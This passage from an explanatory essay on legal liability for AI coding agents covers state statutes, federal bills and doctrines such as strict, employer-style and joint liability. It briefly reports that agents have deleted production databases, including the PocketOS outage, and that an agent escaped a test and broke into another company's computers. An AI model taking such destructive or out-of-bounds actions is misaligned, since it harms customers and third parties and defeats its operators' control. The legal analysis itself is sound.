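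This covers the model's developer, the tool vendor and the deploying firm. It probably doesn't cover an infrastructure provider that only received the agent's request, because it didn't develop, modify or use the AI. Cursor therefore couldn't use Railway's phrase "rogue customer AI" as a defence in a Californian court, but Railway might still be able to make that argument.

The statute removes a bad argument, but defendants can still dispute causation, claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another party. The statute also doesn't create a new duty or let anyone recover purely financial losses, so it doesn't give the victims of an outage a new claim.

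The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) goes further in dividing fault, but it applies much more narrowly, to technology that influences important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. If such a decision leads to a discrimination claim, the court must divide responsibility between "developers" and "deployers" according to their relative fault. The law's "deployer" is the business using the technology, much like a deploying firm. Its "developer" is broader than a model developer, because it includes companies that sell or license the technology or make components for it.

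Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026. It replaces Colorado's earlier AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The law covers discrimination, so it won't apply when a coding agent deletes a database, but its design is interesting as a model for outages. A developer is liable only if the customer used the product in a way the developer intended, advertised or documented. The law also voids contract terms that make one side cover liability for the other side's part in the discrimination.

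If Colorado applied the same design to outages, a vendor that advertised its agent for production systems would find it hard to deny responsibility for an accident in one. But the vendor could write "not for production use" in its documentation, knowing that most customers would ignore it. A good version of the law would have to account for how customers actually use the product.

### What has Congress proposed?

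No federal law settles who pays for an agent's mistakes. The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The act was still a discussion draft on 4 December 2026, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), says that states could adopt stronger protections but doesn't mention the liability rule.

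The rule plainly fits an agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers, which has happened this year. It is less clear how the rule would apply to an ordinary outage. When the PocketOS agent deleted the database, the rental businesses were third parties, but the agent acted against PocketOS, which was using the model and might not count as a third party.

The word "unintended" could also cause disputes. Alexey Grigorev went along with the command that destroyed his website's database, but he didn't intend that result. If the rule covered every unwanted result, the developer would pay for its customers' mistakes as well as its model's. Unless the final bill deals with purely financial loss, courts would also have to decide whether a business can claim for missed sales.

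*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which appeared on 7 October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Some senators from both parties are pressing for criminal as well as civil liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They are concerned about misuse and rogue agents that carry out cyberattacks, but a rule that covered "users" could also affect firms that deploy coding agents.

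Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in June 2025. Her RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits if they published information about how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat (2025). Developers would probably disclose more, which would help customers choose safer tools, but customers would lose some of their ability to sue when a tool failed. Congress hasn't passed the bill. If it doesn't do so before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the bill will lapse and somebody would have to reintroduce it.

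### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Under strict liability, the victims of an outage would not have to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when the developer holds most of the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues cite an argument for it from Escola v. Coca-Cola (1944), a California case in which an exploding bottle injured a waitress. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that the manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. A model developer with millions of users can do the same. Strict liability would also give the developer a reason to reduce destructive actions that a court might not call negligent.

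The argument is weaker for lost business data than for an injured waitress. She couldn't have protected herself from the bottle, but a firm can keep a separate backup, and the developer can't make it do so. If the developer paid for every lost database, some firms would stop keeping backups. Comparative fault would limit this problem, because a court could deduct a large share of a firm's damages if it had no backup.

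Small developers would find it harder than large ones to cover their customers' losses. Suppose a start-up sells a coding agent to 1,000 firms at $2,000 a year, and each firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of losing $200,000 through the agent's mistakes. The start-up should expect one loss a year, which would take 10% of its $2 million revenue. But there is about a 2% chance of four or more losses in a year, which would take at least 40%. A company with a million such customers would also expect to pay 10% of its revenue, but if the losses were independent, its yearly bill would rarely be more than about 6% above or below average.

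Under strict liability, a start-up would need insurance to survive a bad year, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Without affordable cover, only a few large companies might be able to stay in the market. They would be vulnerable too, because one flawed model could cause thousands of losses at once.

Strict liability makes most sense for injuries and private data, which is roughly where the European Union has imposed it. For business data, a better start would be to require proof of fault but make developers hand over their records. That would address the imbalance in evidence without making developers pay, regardless of fault, for losses that firms could have prevented by keeping backups.

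### Should an agent count as an employee?

An employer pays for the careless mistakes its employees make at work, even if it hired and supervised them well. Nguyen and colleagues set out the case for treating an AI system in the same way. A company can't avoid liability by pointing out that an employee made an independent decision, so it shouldn't be able to do so when an AI makes one. Equal treatment would also remove one reason to replace staff with software.

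Nguyen and colleagues treat the company behind the AI as the employer. For a coding agent, the deploying firm is a closer match, since it assigns the work, controls the agent's access and benefits from the result. The agent also resembles a temporary worker from a staffing agency, and courts dealing with such workers often ask which company controlled the task. Control over a coding agent is split, because the firm chose the task and the developer shaped how the model would do it.

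If the deploying firm is the employer, its customers would only have to show that the agent did something a competent engineer would not have done. Deleting a disk without checking what was on it would probably qualify. They wouldn't have to show that the firm had supervised the agent badly.

A firm that would have to pay if its engineer deleted customers' data can't easily explain why it should pay nothing when an agent doing the same job deletes it. Small firms would fairly object that they can train and dismiss an employee, whereas a developer can change a model's behaviour overnight without asking them. But the firm still decides which access tokens the agent can reach.

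Employer-style liability would not let outage victims such as the ski shops recover their missed sales unless legislators also changed the rule on financial loss. An employer is liable only for what the employee could be liable for, and an engineer who carelessly deletes a database usually isn't liable to the firm's customers for sales they miss as a result.

### Should each company be liable for the whole loss?

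Joint liability addresses cases where each supplier blames the others and one of them can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception to the usual rules for dividing fault, under which anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care would be jointly and severally liable. They propose this partly because their mock jurors often shifted the AI's share of the fault to the victim or the user. Joint liability wouldn't restore what victims lose when jurors assign them more of the fault, but it would stop a shift of fault between the user and the AI company from affecting how much victims can collect.

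The obvious objection is that a company with 1% of the fault could have to pay for nearly everything. Supporters can answer that somebody has to bear a bankrupt company's share, and that a careless company deserves less sympathy than a careful victim. This answer is convincing when the victim did nothing wrong, like the rental businesses in the PocketOS outage. When the victim ignored its own backups, the answer is less convincing, and dividing the bankrupt company's share in proportion to fault seems fairer.

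The proposal also covers users, so a five-person software firm could be liable for a whole outage alongside suppliers thousands of times its size. In principle, it could recover the suppliers' shares from them, but its contracts might prevent this. Legislators who want joint liability to protect customers without ruining small firms should stop suppliers from using their liability caps against a firm that has already paid more than its share. In the ski-hire case, this would cut the software firm's final bill from $80,400 to $60,000.
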